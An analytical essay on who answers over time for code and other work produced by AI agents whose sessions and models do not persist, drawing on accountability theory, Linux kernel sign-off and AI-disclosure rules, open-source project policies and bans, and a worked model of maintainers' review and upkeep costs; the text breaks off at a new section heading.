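# Who Answers Over Time for Work Produced by AI Agents That Do Not Persist

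## What accountability requires and what an agent lacks

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task, such as writing and submitting code, with little supervision. Agents now write software, research papers and decisions that stay in use for years. An agent's session, meaning one run of the system on one task, usually ends within hours, and the company that supplies the underlying model may withdraw it a year or so later. Someone may still have to answer for the work after that. Programmers, journal editors and lawyers disagree about who that should be and what answering for something involves.

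### One change over two years

The problem is easiest to see in software projects, because they keep a dated history of every change. In an invented example, clinics book appointments with a free program, and a few volunteers look after its code in a repository, the shared store of a project's files and their history. A user opens an issue, an entry in the project's list of problems, because the calendar loads slowly. One of the developers assigns the issue to an agent, which makes that developer the operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent running and directs it. The agent finds that the calendar is slow because the program looks up each country's clock rules again for every appointment. It writes a change that copies the rules into the program once and reads them from there.

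The agent then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a parallel copy of the code) into another, with a place to discuss them first. A maintainer, someone who decides what enters the project and keeps it working afterwards, reads the change, sees that the calendar is faster and merges it into the program. GitHub, the company that hosts the code of many such projects, documents the same routine for its own agent, Copilot. When a user assigns Copilot an issue, it starts a session, opens a pull request and asks for a review. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared the documentation of four coding agents with the providers' terms and found that GitHub bars Copilot from approving or merging its own pull request.

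Some time after the session ends, the provider retires the model. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent product, and here there may be two such companies. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired the August 2025 version of Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026 and the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2026.

Two years after the merge, a government moves the date on which its clocks change. The copied rules are now wrong, and for a week the clinics in that country book every patient an hour off. The project's history still shows the change, the merge, and the agent's account as author with the developer as co-author, but little else. Farrag and Saber report that GitHub's audit log, which records who approved a change, keeps its entries for 180 days. In all the documentation they collected, they found no record that would show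 whether anyone had checked the code.

### Four kinds of continuity

Continuity here means four things, and a party can have some without the others: memory of the work, a stable identity across sessions and model versions, availability to answer questions about the work later, and assets or standing that a sanction could affect. After two years, the clinics' agent has none of them. Two common remedies, stored memory and a permanent account name, restore less continuity than one might expect.

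Products have gone furthest in supplying memory. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), Copilot stores useful facts about a repository, such as coding conventions and dependencies between files, and checks them against the current code before applying them. GitHub deletes any fact that goes unused for 28 days, though the timer may restart with each use. So a fact like "the clock rules are in this file" could survive for two years if later sessions kept using it. But a store of facts about the code is unlikely to record why the agent put the rules there, or whether it considered that governments change them. Some agents keep much more. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, includes permissions, standing commitments and provenance records (stored accounts of where work came from) in that state. The survey contrasts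 these agents with an assistant that forgets after each task, and so can make an error that doesn't last. That contrast fails for code, because the clinics' agent forgot everything and its error still remained in the merged change.

A permanent account name does not restore an agent's memory, though it may lead a reader to a record of earlier work. Copilot's commits (the saved changes in a project's history), for example, link to the log of the session that produced them. Copilot appears in a project under one account, copilot-swe-agent, and anyone can look up the changes made under it. This makes its identity seem stable, but GitHub lets some users choose the model for each task, so two changes under the same name may come from different models. A maintainer can use the name to find the record of a change but can learn little from it about what wrote the code.

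Stored history does not settle identity either. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes an agent called Paul that began to treat Paul as somebody else. This happened because the software around the model sent the instructions describing Paul when a session began but left them out when it resumed, although the whole conversation stayed in place. Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault on purpose. In sessions that resumed without the instructions and went through at least one automatic check-in, the agent failed in 37 of 40, for instance by calling Paul a third party or by not recognising that a user was writing to it. When the software sent the instructions every time, the agent failed in none of 20 sessions. History did have some effect, since after a rich exchange with a human the agent showed no such confusion in 20 sessions without the instructions.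 These tests cover one model in one kind of setup, and they measure which identity the model speaks from, not who wrote a piece of code. They are still evidence against assuming that an agent is the same one as before because it has the old transcript.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) raises the more general question of whether two processes are both the original agent if someone copies the same memory into each. It answers with rules about what must stay continuous and who may authorise a successor, so in effect people have to decide what counts as the same agent and write it down. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which investigators arrive three months after an offence and find that some of the agents no longer exist and that nobody claims the one that gave the authorisation. The paper distinguishes thin identity, which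 links each action to a human, from thick identity, which draws a boundary around one lasting AI.

The model that did the work may no longer be available. On the platforms that Anthropic runs, a request to a retired model returns an error. Anthropic preserves the weights of its old models (the numbers that make up a trained model), but that does not help a maintainer with a question this week. The maintainer can still assign a new issue to the same account and ask why the clock rules sit inside the program, and a new session, probably on a newer model, will read the code and reply. The reply may well be right, but it comes from a session that did not do the original work, and the maintainer could have had much the same from any other agent or from a programmer who had never seen the project.

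Neither remedy addresses assets and standing. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, use "addressability" to mean that others can identify an entity, communicate with it and subject it to consequences. One of their precedents is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a judgment, because the owners may live abroad or hide behind shell companies. A finished session leaves nothing to seize. The project can block the agent's account, but the people who wanted to use the agent bear that loss. Leibo and colleagues worry about an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. The clinics have the opposite problem, because the agent has gone while the people are all still there.

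### The agent against Bovens's definition

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum may question it and judge the answer, and consequences for the actor may follow. A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. People often use "accountability" loosely to mean decent conduct, but Bovens wanted a sense narrow enough to check whether a given official is accountable at all.

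The clinics can easily find a forum. The maintainers can hold an inquiry on the project's discussion page, the clinics can complain, and a court might take the case. An actor is harder to find. While the pull request was open, the agent looked much like one, because reviewers could comment on the change and ask for a revision. Even then, it responded because its provider had built it to, and it owed nobody a reply once the maintainer had merged the change. A new session can explain the code, but Bovens's actor explains its own conduct, and the new session would be explaining another session's. The forum can still pass judgement by finding the change careless and removing it.

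The requirement that an agent most clearly fails is that the actor can face consequences. Bovens includes this possibility in his definition of accountability because without it the actor is only supplying information. A damaged reputation is enough to count, but it is hard to see what would count as damage to a session that ended two years ago. Anthropic retires models to make room for new ones, whatever their record, so retirement is not a penalty either. If a failure drives customers away from the agent product, the provider bears the consequences, and the provider is then the actor. Bovens allows this because an organisation can be an actor.

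A complete log of the session would not change this result. Bovens treats openness as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because it does not ensure that any particular forum will examine what is disclosed. He adds that accountability also works in advance, through prevention and anticipation. A programmer who expects questions next year has a reason to leave a note about the clock rules today. An agent may leave the same note if its training or instructions lead it to, but not because it will have to face the maintainer next year.

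### The responsibility gap

If the agent cannot be the actor, putting a person or a company in its place can be unjust, according to an argument that predates today's agents. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. Operators who use an ordinary machine as its manual describes accept responsibility for the results, and if the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. This rule does not work for a machine that learns while it operates. Matthias's example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this, so nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.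 Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap. He notes that society already accepts some losses of this kind. When a remotely steered vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and everyone shares the cost.

The clinics' program is a weaker case than the lift. The developer could not have predicted which change the agent would write, but the agent produced a fixed text, and the maintainer could read it for as long as she liked before merging. Whether there is a gap depends on how much control that reading gave her. In a footnote, Matthias considers a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available. He rejects the suggestion that an expert should verify each result, arguing that if there were enough experts, nobody would need the machine. Projects that use coding agents do have programmers, but they use agents to save those programmers'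 time, and a review thorough enough to close the gap would use up some of the time saved.

### Explaining, repairing and paying

Answering for a piece of work can mean explaining to the people affected why it is as it is, putting it right, or bearing the loss. In a small firm, a human author might do the first two while the firm does the third, so people seldom need to separate these jobs. They need to when an agent produces the work, because each job requires a different kind of continuity.

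Repairing code requires hardly any memory of how it was written. A person who can read the code can replace the copied clock rules, and so can a new session of the same agent product. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that agents do a good deal of such work. Explaining the code requires memory or an adequate record. In the clinics' case, the best explanation might come from the developer who wrote the instructions, or from the maintainer if she remembers why the change looked safe.

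Paying requires assets, and contracts can affect who has to pay. Farrag and Saber read eighteen policy documents from seven providers and found that the terms generally make the user, rather than the provider, responsible for the output. Here, that user would be the developer. The clinics did not sign those terms, so what they can recover depends on liability, which is accountability that the law enforces, usually by making someone pay for harm.

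All three jobs can get done without anybody being accountable in Bovens's sense. If an insurer pays the clinics, a new session fixes the code and a stored log shows how the mistake happened, nobody has had to justify anything. Some people would call that a failure and others a perfectly good outcome.

### People leave too

Code stays in use after the programmers who wrote it change jobs, lose interest or die. Even programmers who stay do not always return to their code. In the earlier studies that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite, developers fixed roughly half of their own defects. A volunteer who contributes one change under a pseudonym and never returns gives the project little more continuity than an agent does, and probably leaves no log of the session. Since absent authors are not new, the question is what differs when the author was an agent.

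Part of the answer is a matter of degree. A former contributor may not reply to an email, but if she does, she replies from memory. She might have stayed for ten years, whereas the agent's session was always going to end that day. The larger difference concerns the time when the work was done. A human author could have formed a judgement about the clock rules and had a reputation to lose if the judgement was bad, and the maintainer who merged the change was a second such person. Take the author away and there remain the maintainer, who may have read quickly, and the developer, who may not have read at all. The share of responsibility that the author used to carry has to go to someone else, or else the project has to do without it. There are six main views about where it should go:

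- The person who submits the work answers for all of it, whichever tool wrote it.
- The community that accepts the work answers for it from then on, and may therefore refuse what it does not want to maintain.
- The named author answers, as in scholarly publishing, so only someone who can do that may sign.
- The operator or the provider should be liable, because one directs the agent and the other builds it.
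- The agent itself should answer, under a lasting identity to which the law can attach duties and penalties.
- Nobody in particular has to answer, provided that records and checks survive with which others can find a fault and correct it.

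## The view that the person who submits the work answers for it

On this view, the developer who gave the slow calendar to an agent answers for the copied clock rules. He chose to use an agent, chose the task, and could have thrown the result away. He also meets Bovens's definition in a way the agent does not. The maintainers can ask him why the rules sit inside the program, he can try to justify it, and if his answer is poor, they will probably trust his next change less. The providers' terms generally make him responsible too.

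Defenders of this view can answer Matthias, who argued that people are responsible only for what they control. The developer controlled whether the agent's code went to the project, even though he could not control what the agent would write. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, part of the documentation for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), applies this principle by saying that contributors should not submit a change they cannot understand and defend. A developer who submits code he doesn't understand has therefore done something wrong even if no fault ever appears. The operator of Matthias's lift had no comparable moment of control, because the lift went on adapting after he had switched it on.

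Another argument for this view is that if using an agent reduced a contributor's responsibility, people would have a reason to use one for the changes they least wanted to answer for. Holding submitters equally responsible whatever tools they use removes that reason. It also means maintainers don't need to work out how much of a change a machine wrote, which they often can't do.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, makes the point more rudely. In October 2026, when another developer asked for clear expectations about the use of AI, Torvalds replied that the project might as well forbid compilers, the programs that turn readable code into machine instructions. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), he wants developers to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. The comparison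 with compilers is weaker than it sounds. Programmers rarely read a compiler's output, because a good compiler treats the same code the same way every time and its own developers fix it when it goes wrong. An agent's output becomes part of the project's own code, so somebody there has to read it. Torvalds's demand that developers understand what they are doing does account for this difference.

Finally, the view requires few new rules or procedures. The commit message that introduced the guidelines on generated content in the Linux kernel's *Documentation* describes them as a clarification of what the community has expected for years, which was mainly a signature.

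### What a sign-off certifies

The kernel adopted the Developer Certificate of Origin in 2004, after the software company SCO had gone to court over code that it accused IBM of copying into Linux. Many other projects now use the same text. A contributor accepts it by adding a line to the change with the words "Signed-off-by", a name and an email address. The text has four clauses:

- (a) The contributor created the change, wholly or partly, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence.
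- (b) The change builds on earlier work which, as far as the contributor knows, carries a suitable open-source licence, and that licence allows the contributor to submit the modified version.
- (c) Somebody else who certified (a), (b) or (c) handed the change directly to the contributor, who has not altered it.
- (d) The contributor understands that the project is public, and that a record of the contribution, including the sign-off, will remain indefinitely and may circulate with the code.

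The signer certifies the fourth clause and one of the first three. Clause (c) allows a chain of signatures, so a maintainer who passes a change along adds a second one below the first.

Code from an agent fits these clauses awkwardly. Clause (c) does not apply, because the agent is not a person who can certify anything. Clause (a) applies easily if the developer wrote part of the change, but less easily if he wrote only the instructions. Clause (b) raises the question of what earlier work the model drew on. The signer usually cannot find this out, although he has to certify only to the best of his knowledge.

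Kernel maintainers argued about this at their 2025 Maintainers Summit. *Leading items* (LWN, 2025) reports that Steve Rostedt said code from language models may raise legal concerns that other tools do not, and Greg Kroah-Hartman answered that the existing sign-off should cover the legal side. Rostedt agreed that submitters are responsible for their code, but he asked what would happen if a court ruled that a model violated copyright years after the kernel had accepted code from it. The project would then face a large cleanup, regardless of who had signed off. Ted Ts'o pointed out that developers can already submit code they have no right to, for instance by skipping their employer's approval process, and that this has almost never caused trouble. Jiri Kosina replied that the problem could grow as producing code gets easier. The reassuring record Ts'o cited comes from people who knew where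 their code came from, so it is less informative about people who can't know.

### The kernel's rule and the Assisted-by line

The debate had begun that summer. Corbet (2025), who maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for LWN, traced it to an article about a June talk by Sasha Levin, a kernel developer who had used a language model to generate a patch (a proposed change, sent by email). When the maintainers met in Tokyo on 10 December, Levin reported some consensus that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated patches are unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools in some manner. Torvalds saw no need for a special line to disclose the tool, since the description of the change could mention it. Levin said he would document such a line anyway but would not try to enforce its use.

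He sent the document to the mailing list on 23 December. The commit, Levin (2025), carries his sign-off followed by Corbet's, so the document was added under the procedure it describes. It's FOSS reported in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) that the document shipped with Linux 7.0.

That version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add a sign-off, on the ground that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add a personal sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. The document also asks for an Assisted-by line naming the tool, the model version and any specialised analysis tools used.

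If the clinics' project had followed this format, the history might contain an entry like this invented one:

```
calendar: keep clock rules in a local table

The calendar looked up each country's clock rules again for every appointment, which made busy days slow to load. Copying the rules into the program once and reading them from there would avoid the repeated lookups.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4-1
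Signed-off-by: Peter Lind <peter@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Helen Marsh <helen@example.org>
```

Five years later, a reader can see from the first line which part of the program changed. The paragraph below it gives the reason for the change, and the reader could use that to work out why the bookings went wrong. But the reader can't tell from it whether anyone considered that governments change their clocks.

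The Assisted-by line names a model that the provider has since retired, so nobody can ask it anything. By then the line would be useful mainly for searching. If a court ruled against that model, as Rostedt feared, or if the model turned out to make one kind of mistake often, a maintainer could list every change that named it. The line doesn't show how much of the change the model wrote.

Peter Lind signed to certify the right to submit the code, and his signature includes an address that may no longer work. Helen Marsh signed as the maintainer who accepted the code. Neither signature is evidence that the signer understood the change, although under the kernel's rules Lind should have.

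The kernel's Assisted-by line lasted less than a year in its full form, which named the model. On 1 July 2026 Brauner (2026) proposed to shorten it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names gave proprietary companies free advertising and added little information. At least one maintainer was already removing the lines before applying patches. The next day Layton (2026) proposed to drop the requirement altogether, partly because it was unclear why the project wanted the information. Ts'o, quoted in Carvalho Chehab (2026), objected to model names because some developers use unreleased products whose names may not be public. The next version of *AI Coding Assistants* specified only the short form.

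At the Prague summit on 8 October, the maintainers agreed to abandon the line. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites LWN's count that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle, about 10 percent, carried the line. One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that roughly 90 percent of contributors now use language models. The gap is too wide for the difference between counting changes and counting contributors to explain much of it. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others did not disclose their use because they feared a backlash. Corbet told the meeting that the project should either enforce the requirement or drop it.

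The current *AI Coding Assistants* has no section on the line, but it retains word for word the ban on agents signing and the statement that the human bears full responsibility. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and participants at the summit suggested putting that in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. A cover letter does not automatically enter the project's history, so a reader five years later may have to look for it in an email archive. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will readily be able to tell whether they came from AI-generated code.

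That is a loss, though a smaller one than if more people had used the line. A search for it would have found only the tenth of contributions that came from people who were honest and well-informed, too few for Rostedt's cleanup. Dropping the line is also consistent with the view, because if the signer answers for everything, the project doesn't need to know which tool was used to know whom to ask.

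### Answering reviewers in person

The development guide of Scientific Python, a community around Python's research software, offers projects three template policies, from welcoming to restrictive. All three forbid an AI to sign off on a change or appear as its co-author. The guide compares an agent under a developer's direction to a power tool and advises the developer, "You own the result." It still recommends crediting the tool with the kernel's Assisted-by line with the model named, a form that the kernel itself has dropped. The recommendation is meant to help with review, not to assign blame, since a reviewer who knows which model wrote the code can check it with a model from a different family.

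The welcoming template and the middle one add a duty that the kernel's document on AI assistants does not spell out. Contributors must respond to reviewers themselves. The middle template also requires that a human reviewed every line and can explain the change, and that a maintainer agreed to the change before anyone opened the pull request. (How widely projects have adopted such policies, and how strict they are, is a matter for the maintainers' side of the argument.)

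The duty to answer questions personally strengthens accountability. A signature looks the same whether or not the signer has read the code, but a conversation is harder to fake, at least if the contributor isn't passing the questions to the agent. If Marsh had asked Lind what happens when a country changes its clocks, Lind would have had to think about it or admit that he had not. The guide allows contributors to use AI to get around a language barrier or a disability, and it asks anyone whose agent replies for them to disclose it. So a reviewer can't judge whether a contributor understands the code by how fluent a reply is or whether a machine wrote it.

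This duty, too, covers only the time before the merge. None of the three templates requires a contributor to answer questions a year later.

### Named people inside companies

Companies are in a better position because they employ the people who sign and can assign someone else when one of them leaves. Many use a code owners file, which lists the people or teams responsible for each part of a program. GitHub asks the owners to review any change to their part, and the company can block the merge until an owner approves. The owner of the calendar code is therefore responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote it. If Lind and Marsh had both left, the clinics' complaint would still have reached a named person, as long as someone had kept the file up to date.

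Some managers want more than that for AI-written changes. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's retail business, after a run of outages, would have senior engineers approve the AI-assisted changes of junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputed parts of the report, so it is weak evidence of a settled rule. Senior approval could help because a senior engineer probably knows more about what else a change could break and has more standing to lose. But two signers can each end up relying on the other, and requiring approval doesn't by itself make the approver understand the code.

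Singapore's government has issued similar advice for organisations in general. The Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. One of the framework's four parts concerns making humans meaningfully accountable. The framework advises organisations to allocate responsibilities among their own staff and between themselves and outside suppliers. It also advises them to decide when an agent must wait for human approval, for example before an irreversible action. The kernel puts full responsibility on one submitter, whereas Singapore's framework divides it among several roles. This division suits a company, which can write the roles into contracts and job descriptions, but a volunteer project can do little of this with a stranger who sends one patch.

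### A signature does not promise upkeep

A sign-off covers the origin of a change at the moment of signing. Signing the Developer Certificate of Origin does not commit anyone to repair the code later or even to answer an email about it. Only clause (d) concerns the future, and it covers keeping the record. The kernel document's phrase about full responsibility sounds broader, but the document sets no period for that responsibility and describes no duty after the merge. Lind could have followed every rule in this section and still left the project a month later.

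Linux kernel documentation suggests why Lind's absence might matter. It recommends that an AI assistant write a fix in the session where it found the bug, because the model's reasoning is still available there and the fix tends to be better. Two years later, that reasoning is gone. If Lind understood the change, he may remember some of it. But if he has left too, whoever repairs the clock rules has to start from the code and a short message.

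Work sometimes changes hands before it enters the project. In October 2026 Torvalds posted ten patches to relieve a bottleneck that occurs when many processors read the same file. Anthropic's Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that reviewers found a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which simultaneous operations finish. Torvalds then handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same bottleneck before. The handover was not irresponsible, since it was public and Shutsemau knew the problem. But Torvalds had submitted the code and was no longer looking after it, and the rule that the submitter answers for the work does not cover that change.

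Defenders of the view can reply that the kernel project never required human authors to maintain their patches either. People have always submitted patches and disappeared, and the project copes because it records separately who maintains which code. A script in the kernel's files identifies the maintainers and mailing lists for the code that a patch touches. When someone fixes a bug, a "Fixes" line in the new change identifies the earlier change that caused it, which leads back to the people who signed it. On this view, the signature was only meant to establish who vouched for the code when it came in. It does that as well for an agent's code as for a person's, and people have a reason to read carefully before signing because their names will stay in the history.

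The reply is convincing about the signature but less convincing about the comparison with human authors. Writing a patch by hand took time, which limited how many patches could arrive and made it likely that at least one person had once understood each of them. With an agent, a contributor can sign in a minute for code that took no effort to write, and the maintainers who merge it may have to look after it for years. The defenders themselves say that upkeep falls to those maintainers, who did not choose to use the agent.

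## The view that those who must maintain the work may refuse it

If maintainers must do the upkeep, they have a strong claim to decide what they take on. Peter Lind could have promised Helen Marsh that he would look after the clock rules, but a project can't hold a volunteer to such a promise, and two years later the clinics would still have brought their complaint to her. On this view, the project answers for whatever it has merged, so it may refuse work that nobody will take responsibility for, even if the work runs perfectly when it arrives.

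Matthias's point about control supports this. If Marsh had to accept every change that passed the tests, she would be answering for code she had no say in. Lind could still have his faster calendar if she refused his change, because an open-source licence lets him copy the whole program, add the change and maintain the copy (a fork) himself. He could not demand that Marsh maintain it.

A project also usually has more continuity than a submitter. Individual maintainers leave, but the project keeps its history, discussion page and name, so the clinics know where to complain. Users rely on someone there knowing the code. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) cites the policy of one project, SciActive, which refuses AI-written changes partly because its users trust the maintainers to understand what is in the program.

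### Cheap to write, slow to read

Robles and German describe review as an investment under uncertainty, because a maintainer has to spend time on a change before she knows whether it is worth having. She used to be able to take the effort of writing a patch as a sign that it was probably decent, and that a newcomer whose patch was poor might still care enough to be worth teaching. An agent can now produce the patch, the tests, the description and even the replies to reviewers, so she can infer much less from any of them.

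Reading changes has not become easier at the same rate as writing them. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) quotes the maintainers of immich, a photo program, who ask people not to send changes generated by a language model because such changes need "a large amount of back-and-forth". The clearest figures concern security reports, which also take time to read. In February 2026, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws. Its lead developer cited AI-generated reports arriving at roughly eight times the normal rate, according to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026). None of them proved genuine, whereas more than 15 percent of earlier reports had.

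Much of this reading is unpaid. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, a volunteer maintainer writes that for every project with a funded maintainer there are millions with an unpaid one, looking at a growing backlog and wondering whether to give up the weekend. The "millions" are rhetorical, but the maintainer's lost time is real, and the person who sent the patch doesn't share that loss.

### A worked example

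The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, and it counts everything in hours of the maintainers' time. V is the value of a change, meaning the most hours the maintainers would spend to have it. R is the time they need to review it. U is the upkeep over the life of the change, with later years discounted because the project may have dropped the feature by then. The chance that the contributor returns and does the upkeep is p. The maintainers should accept the change if

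V > R + (1 − p) × U

Suppose the calendar change is worth 20 hours, takes 4 hours to review and needs 5 hours of upkeep a year for five years. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, those 25 hours of upkeep count as about 19 today.

| | Contributor who probably returns | Contributor who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of return (p) | 60% | 0% |
| Review | 4.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Upkeep left to the maintainers | 7.6 hours | 19.0 hours |
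| Total cost | 11.6 hours | 23.0 hours |
| Value | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse |

The code is identical in both columns. Marsh's decision changes from refusing the code to accepting it when the chance that Lind will come back reaches about 16 percent, so Marsh need not be confident that he will. But if Lind can't explain the code and the review takes 10 hours, the chance has to be at least 47 percent.

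Under the model, maintainers also have a reason not to refuse everything. If a review takes four hours, a change that needs less than about 4.2 hours of upkeep a year is worth accepting from anybody, including someone who will never return. Many small bug fixes must need less than that. Yet among 209 projects, Robles and German found only one, the database DuckDB, whose AI policy explicitly treats bug fixes differently from new features.

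Some maintainers would add another term. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Cro (2026), who works at the foundation behind the programming language Zig, argues that most of a contributor's value lies in later contributions, so a project bets on the person more than on the first patch. If a contributor who returns also brings other work worth 60 hours, the decision in the example flips at a chance of only 4 percent. This explains why Zig's maintainers help newcomers finish patches they could often have written faster themselves. It also explains why they are so wary of agents, since they can learn little from an agent's patch about the person they are betting on. The argument assumes that people who submit agent-written patches are less likely to become useful contributors, which Cro supports with Zig's experience rather than figures.

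### Conditions, bans and closed doors

Most projects with a policy accept AI-written code on conditions. In the largest count, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found a policy in 245 of them, then added 36 from well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83.3 percent permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9 percent (42 policies) forbid it. Bans therefore cover about 2 percent of all the projects and organisations examined, and the search found no policy in most of the popular projects.

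Other studies find bans more often, largely because of how they chose their projects. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) read the rules of 67 prominent projects as of February 2026. They classed 14 as banning AI-assisted work, 40 as allowing it under special conditions, and 13 as relying on the quality rules that they apply to everyone. Robles and German counted 42 bans among their 209 projects, but about half of their sample came from a list compiled by volunteers, on which 36 percent of projects prohibit AI. Neither study set out to estimate how common bans are.

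*The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), a survey by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, has grown to cover 86 organisations. RedMonk found 72 formal policies, most of them permissive. Bans were at first concentrated in low-level system software, where reviewers are scarcest, and have since spread to desktop programs and game engines.

The reasons projects give for their bans fit the economic argument well. Of the 42 projects with bans in Robles and German's sample, 34 cite the burden on maintainers, 33 the quality of the code and 24 uncertainty about copyright. The remedies fit the argument less well. Manita and Amari compared the policies of six large projects and foundations. Three acknowledge the burden on reviewers, but as of May 2026 none of the six capped submissions, imposed a waiting period or sorted submissions automatically. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures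 against low-quality AI submissions across their larger sample. Nearly half were threats to close a pull request with little or no review, and only three limited how many a person may open. Closing a bad pull request quickly takes less work than reviewing it, but a maintainer still has to look at it first.

Zig has one of the strictest bans. Its *Code of Conduct* prohibits code and prose from a language model, paraphrases of such text, and the use of a model for translation or spelling correction. The rules apply only in the project's own spaces, and anyone may start a separate community without them. Cro says that most AI-based contributions to Zig were poor, including code that would not compile and ten-thousand-line pull requests from first-time contributors. He also says that Zig expects contributors to stay responsible for their code for a while after the merge, which the sign-off does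 not require. A project that depends on this has good reason to care who is behind a patch.

LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, chose to require disclosure and human ownership. Its policy, which Manita and Amari quote, makes the contributor "always the author" and fully accountable. Contributors must label AI-assisted changes, read all generated code before asking anyone else to, and be able to answer questions during review. They must also be confident that the work is worth a maintainer's scarce time to review, so they do some of Marsh's calculation before she sees the patch. LLVM also bars agents from the tasks it reserves for beginners, which are meant to teach people and are generally not urgent.

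tldraw, which makes software for drawing on a canvas, closed the door to outside code altogether. In Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, the company's founder explains how this came about. He had set up a command that made an AI model expand his hasty notes into full issues, and some of those issues described bugs that did not exist. Outsiders then pointed their own agents at the issues and sent in fixes for the imaginary bugs. What was missing, he writes, was a person who could read the issue and decide whether it made sense, and outsiders were in no position to do that. On its page tldraw's *Contributing*, the company still declines outside contributions and asks for bug reports and feature requests instead.

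tldraw is a company with investors and commercial customers, so unpaid weekends do not explain its decision. Ruiz argues that outside code is now probably worth "less than zero". The model shows how that could be true. When the maintainers want a change anyway, they will have to maintain it whoever writes it, so they need only compare the time it takes to review the change with the time it takes to write it themselves. Suppose writing it by hand would take them 12 hours and reviewing a stranger's version would take 4. The stranger saves them 8 hours. But if a maintainer who knows the code can write and check the change in 3 hours with an agent, reviewing the stranger's version takes an hour longer.

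That calculation leaves out strangers who keep contributing, as Ruiz once did. He submitted a pull request adding new arrowheads to the drawing program Excalidraw. The maintainers closed it and told him to discuss the idea first. He kept working through several rounds of design, and they merged a new version. He thinks the discussion would matter just as much today, but the code would hardly matter. A project could accept outside discussion while refusing outside code, as tldraw has done, but it would then have to find its next maintainers among people who have never changed the program.

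Other projects have partly restricted outside contributions or followed tldraw. Godot's *Contribution policy 2026* (2026) calls review the largest bottleneck in developing its game engine and announces that anyone with three or fewer merged changes will need permission before proposing a new feature or a major restructuring. The note-taking program Joplin accepts code only from long-term contributors. Under its announcement, *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, someone who had contributed for a year asked whether they could continue. Shigeoka's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (2026) reports that the web browser project Ladybird stopped accepting public pull requests on 5 June 2026.

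### Rules that nobody can check

An obvious objection to a ban is that maintainers often can't tell whether a contributor used AI. The *AI Policy* of typescript-eslint, a TypeScript tool, accepts this and asks people to use AI only for changes they would understand well enough to work on without it. Voluntary labels don't solve the problem. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found an explicit marker of AI use on 5.32 percent of changes in July 2026, up from 0.48 percent the previous August, but could not measure undeclared use. Whether a change is labeled may also depend more on the product than on the contributor's honesty. *Is AI killing open source software* cites a disclosure rate of 80.5 percent for users of Claude and 9 percent for users of GitHub Copilot, and suggests that the difference is partly due to how the two tools work.

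Cro replies that critics who raise this have missed the point of the ban, which is to help maintainers decide whom to invest in. Some contributors told Zig they had not used a language model, but their answers in the discussion soon showed that they had. Someone who secretly uses a model and still answers every question well would get past the ban. But that person understands the code and stays to discuss it, so by Cro's reasoning the project has lost very little.

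I find this a good defence of questioning contributors and a weaker one of banning AI.

The questions expose careless contributors with or without a ban. The ban additionally stops only people who obey it, including careful users who would have disclosed their use of AI. Stricter enforcement risks rejecting work written without AI. Hora and colleagues quote the policy of the JavaScript project Deno, which permits AI but rejects changes on suspicion of undisclosed use, and maintainers' suspicions will sometimes be wrong.

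### Careful users and the maintainers' own agents

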